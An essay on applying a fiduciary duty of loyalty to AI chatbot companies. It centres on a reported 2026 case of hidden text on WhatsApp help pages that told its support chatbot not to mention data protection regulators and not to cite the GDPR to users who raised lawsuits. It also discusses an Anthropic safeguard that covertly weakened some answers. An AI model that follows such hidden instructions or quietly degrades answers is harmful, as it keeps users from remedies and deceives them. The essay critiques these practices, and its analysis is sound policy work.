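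In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog propose a duty that would stop companies from designing digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Companies would not owe those people the same duties that doctors owe patients.

Loyalty could mean obeying the user or serving the user's best interests. Richards and Hartzog prefer the second meaning, because people can't give good instructions about systems they don't understand. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email company that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. An obedient company would erase them at once.

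Under the best-interests version, a company could call any hidden practice good for its users. Richards and Hartzog therefore combine a general ban on conflicts with specific rules on things like collecting data, giving others access to it, and influencing users' choices. For a chat product, the rule on collection might limit storage to the data needed to run the service and keep it safe. The rule on influence could ban a sign-up screen like Anthropic's, which has a large "Accept" button and a training switch already turned on.

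Legislators have tried versions of a duty of loyalty. The Data Care Act, which Democratic senators introduced in 2018, would have barred online services from using users' data to benefit themselves at users' expense if doing so caused material harm or was "unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable user. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 had a title called "Duty of Loyalty". Congress passed neither. The EU's Data Governance Act does impose a fiduciary duty, but only on intermediaries that help individuals share their data with others, so it doesn't cover chatbots.

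In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill on children's companion chatbots that included parts of a duty of loyalty without calling it that. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that its broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using such products.

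### The instructions behind WhatsApp's help pages

A case from October 2026 shows what a duty of loyalty could add. People can delete a WhatsApp account only from inside the app on their main phone, so anyone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait. According to its help page, WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States.

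On 8 October the software company Redact found more text beneath that note, in the page's code, where visitors would not see it. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) quotes the text, which was addressed to an AI system: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The instructions also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

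Another hidden passage, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's own terms or privacy laws such as the GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly".

Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and counted 102 hidden passages on 80 of them. Most were routine, and some protected users. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) mentions one that told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. WhatsApp had removed all the hidden passages by 18 October.

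WIRED reported the story on 19 October after independently checking archived copies of the pages, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). Joshua Breckman, a spokesman for Meta-owned WhatsApp, told WIRED that the text was meant for WhatsApp's support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug that had since been fixed. He said the company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

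Redact sells software for deleting old posts and messages, so it gains from stories like this one, but the archived copies confirm the wording. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions. Redact read them but did not test the chatbot's answers.

### What the three approaches make of it

Suppose a woman in Lisbon loses her phone and phone number and asks the chatbot to delete her account. If the chatbot follows its instructions, it tells her to wait up to 120 days and doesn't mention anyone who might help.

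Consent has little bearing on whether WhatsApp's support chatbot may leave out some of a customer's options. The customer accepted WhatsApp's terms, and its privacy policy describes the data it collects when people contact support. *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) notes that the company expanded this collection in March. But her complaint is about what the chatbot left out, and a company doesn't normally need customers' permission to decide which subjects its support staff discuss. She could complain of a lack of consent only if the chatbot deceived her, for example by answering no when she asked whether she had any other options.

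WhatsApp met the GDPR's disclosure requirement by telling users in its European privacy policy that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or any other competent authority. But the chatbot's instructions kept that fact out of the conversation in which she needed it. A law requiring companies to publish system prompts, as some already do, would have exposed the instruction sooner. The prospect of publicity seems to have led WhatsApp to remove the text, which disappeared after WIRED asked about it and before the story came out. The removal doesn't show whether WhatsApp also changed the chatbot's instructions.

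Under a duty of loyalty, WhatsApp could not use a user's reliance on its chatbot to keep her from getting a remedy against the company. Similarly, American lawyers who make a serious mistake in a current client's case must tell the client, even though this invites a claim against them. WhatsApp argues that chatbots shouldn't give legal advice, which is sensible, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that mentioning that a regulator exists is not legal advice.

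One way to test an instruction to an AI system is to ask whether an adviser with nothing at stake would follow it. Such an adviser would decline to interpret the GDPR, and would refuse to delete an account for someone who can't prove it is theirs, because an impostor could make the same request. But they would have no reason to hide from users that a regulator exists.

A fair objection is that a support chatbot isn't an adviser, and that nobody expects a shop assistant to volunteer a consumer watchdog's address. Benthall and Shekman note that courts may find a fiduciary relationship outside the usual professions where someone cultivates trust, claims expertise, and has a person's complete trust and reliance. A support chatbot claims expertise, and a locked-out user relies on it, but few people trust WhatsApp's help desk completely. A full fiduciary duty would probably be too much. The narrower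 ban on designing tools against the people who rely on them would be enough to forbid this instruction.

Benthall and Shekman also offer six steps for designing or auditing a system whose operator has fiduciary duties. They take no position on which systems should have them. Applied to the support chatbot, the steps might run like this:

1. **Context.** WhatsApp provides the chatbot to help people with their accounts.
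2. **Principals.** It serves the person asking, not WhatsApp's legal department.
3. **Interests.** A locked-out user wants the account gone quickly and safely.
4. **Conflicts among users.** Other users need protection from impostors who ask WhatsApp to delete their accounts.
5. **Loyalty.** The instruction about regulators serves WhatsApp against the person asking, so it has to go.
6. **Care.** WhatsApp should test whether the chatbot gets the law wrong, and give it a checked answer about complaints.

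### When loyalty to the user would hurt someone else

The woman in Lisbon wanted nothing that would harm anyone. A duty of loyalty is harder to apply to safety filters, watermarks and reports to the police, because they exist partly to protect other people from the user.

Fiduciaries already work within such limits. A lawyer may not help a client commit a crime or lie to a court. The American Bar Association's model rules also let a lawyer break confidentiality to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Erickson likewise expects a loyal chatbot to refuse seriously harmful requests, and would allow disclosure in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations.

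The model rules also cover how to refuse. A lawyer who knows that a client expects help the rules forbid must discuss that limit with the client. A lawyer who disapproves of a deal can decline to draft the contract but can't draft a deliberately bad one. By the same standard, an AI company can refuse to help the student attack a web server, or send the request to a weaker model if it says so. It can't do what Anthropic's hidden safeguard did, and disclosure in the system card would be no defence, because a fiduciary has to tell the client directly.

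A duty of loyalty is harder to apply when motives are mixed. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Fable 5 from speeding up less careful developers, but those developers were also its competitors. Under the rule in *Keech v Sandford*, the company's own stake would be enough to condemn the safeguard, whatever good it did. The visible version would fail on the same grounds, even though it did users little wrong. A workable duty would let a company keep a limit that also serves its own interests, provided that it tells users whenever the limit takes effect and can show a real danger to others.

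A company that tells the police about a user planning a shooting does so to protect the people he might shoot. He may also be better off if someone stops him, but it is more honest for the company to admit that the potential victims' claim outweighs his than to justify the report as loyalty to him. The company still owes him loyalty in everything else, so it should tell the police only what they need.

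Watermarks put a smaller burden on many more people. A loyal adviser would not normally plant evidence in a client's work, and a mark in the Brazilian biologist's translated paper could lead an editor to doubt who wrote it. Readers' interests and EU law still justify the mark, but loyalty adds a duty to help the biologist deal with the consequences. Anthropic could warn the biologist at the time of translation that the text carries the full watermark. It could also supply, on request, a dated certificate that the biologist had submitted a complete Portuguese original. The certificate would not help students cheat, because a student who had Claude write an essay from scratch would have no original to submit.

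Users' interests also conflict with each other. A strict biology filter gives everyone a little protection but seriously frustrates a few researchers. Trustees with several beneficiaries have a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that this duty allows unequal treatment, as long as the trustee doesn't act out of self-interest or favouritism. So a company could send distressed users to a different model because it answers them better, but not because it is cheaper to run.

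### Who would catch a disloyal company?

Redact found WhatsApp's instructions only because of a bug. Normally such instructions stay on the company's servers, where users, journalists and regulators can't see them.

Outsiders can learn something by testing. Suppose a chatbot without the instruction would mention a regulator in 30% of conversations about a failed deletion. If a tester holds 20 such conversations and the chatbot never mentions one, the chance of that result without the instruction is 0.7^20, or about one in 1,250. The tester would have good evidence of an instruction, or of training with the same effect, but would not know the reason for it. Redact, by contrast, had evidence of the instruction but not of the behaviour.

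Testing is a poor way to detect rare practices. Anthropic's hidden safeguard was meant to affect 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 3,000 randomly chosen requests would have had only a 59% chance of triggering it at least once, and would have had no way to recognise the weakened answer. Someone would have to look at the company's records to detect it.

Trust law's solution is to make trustees keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries. If a beneficiary proves that a trustee dealt with the trust for personal gain, the trustee has to justify the deal, and in the strictest cases no justification is accepted. The law could require an AI company to keep every version of its system prompts and a record of each block, change of model and deliberately altered answer. An auditor would compare samples of those records with what users saw. Employees who reported a disloyal practice would need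 protection, since they would often be the first to know.

Private lawsuits would reach only some breaches. Many users have accepted arbitration clauses, so the statute would have to stop users from signing away the duty or their right to sue. The harm to each person is also usually small or hard to prove. Fiduciary law helps here because a court can order the fiduciary to give up its profit even when the client has no measurable loss. If a company made $5 million by selling chats and no user could prove a loss, an ordinary claim for damages might recover nothing, but a fiduciary claim could recover the whole $5 million.

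Public agencies would have to do most of the enforcing. The Data Care Act would have given that role to the FTC and state attorneys general. In the EU, data protection authorities can already demand a company's records, and they learn of many problems from individual complaints. A support chatbot that steers people away from complaining therefore makes the regulator less likely to ask for the chatbot's instructions.
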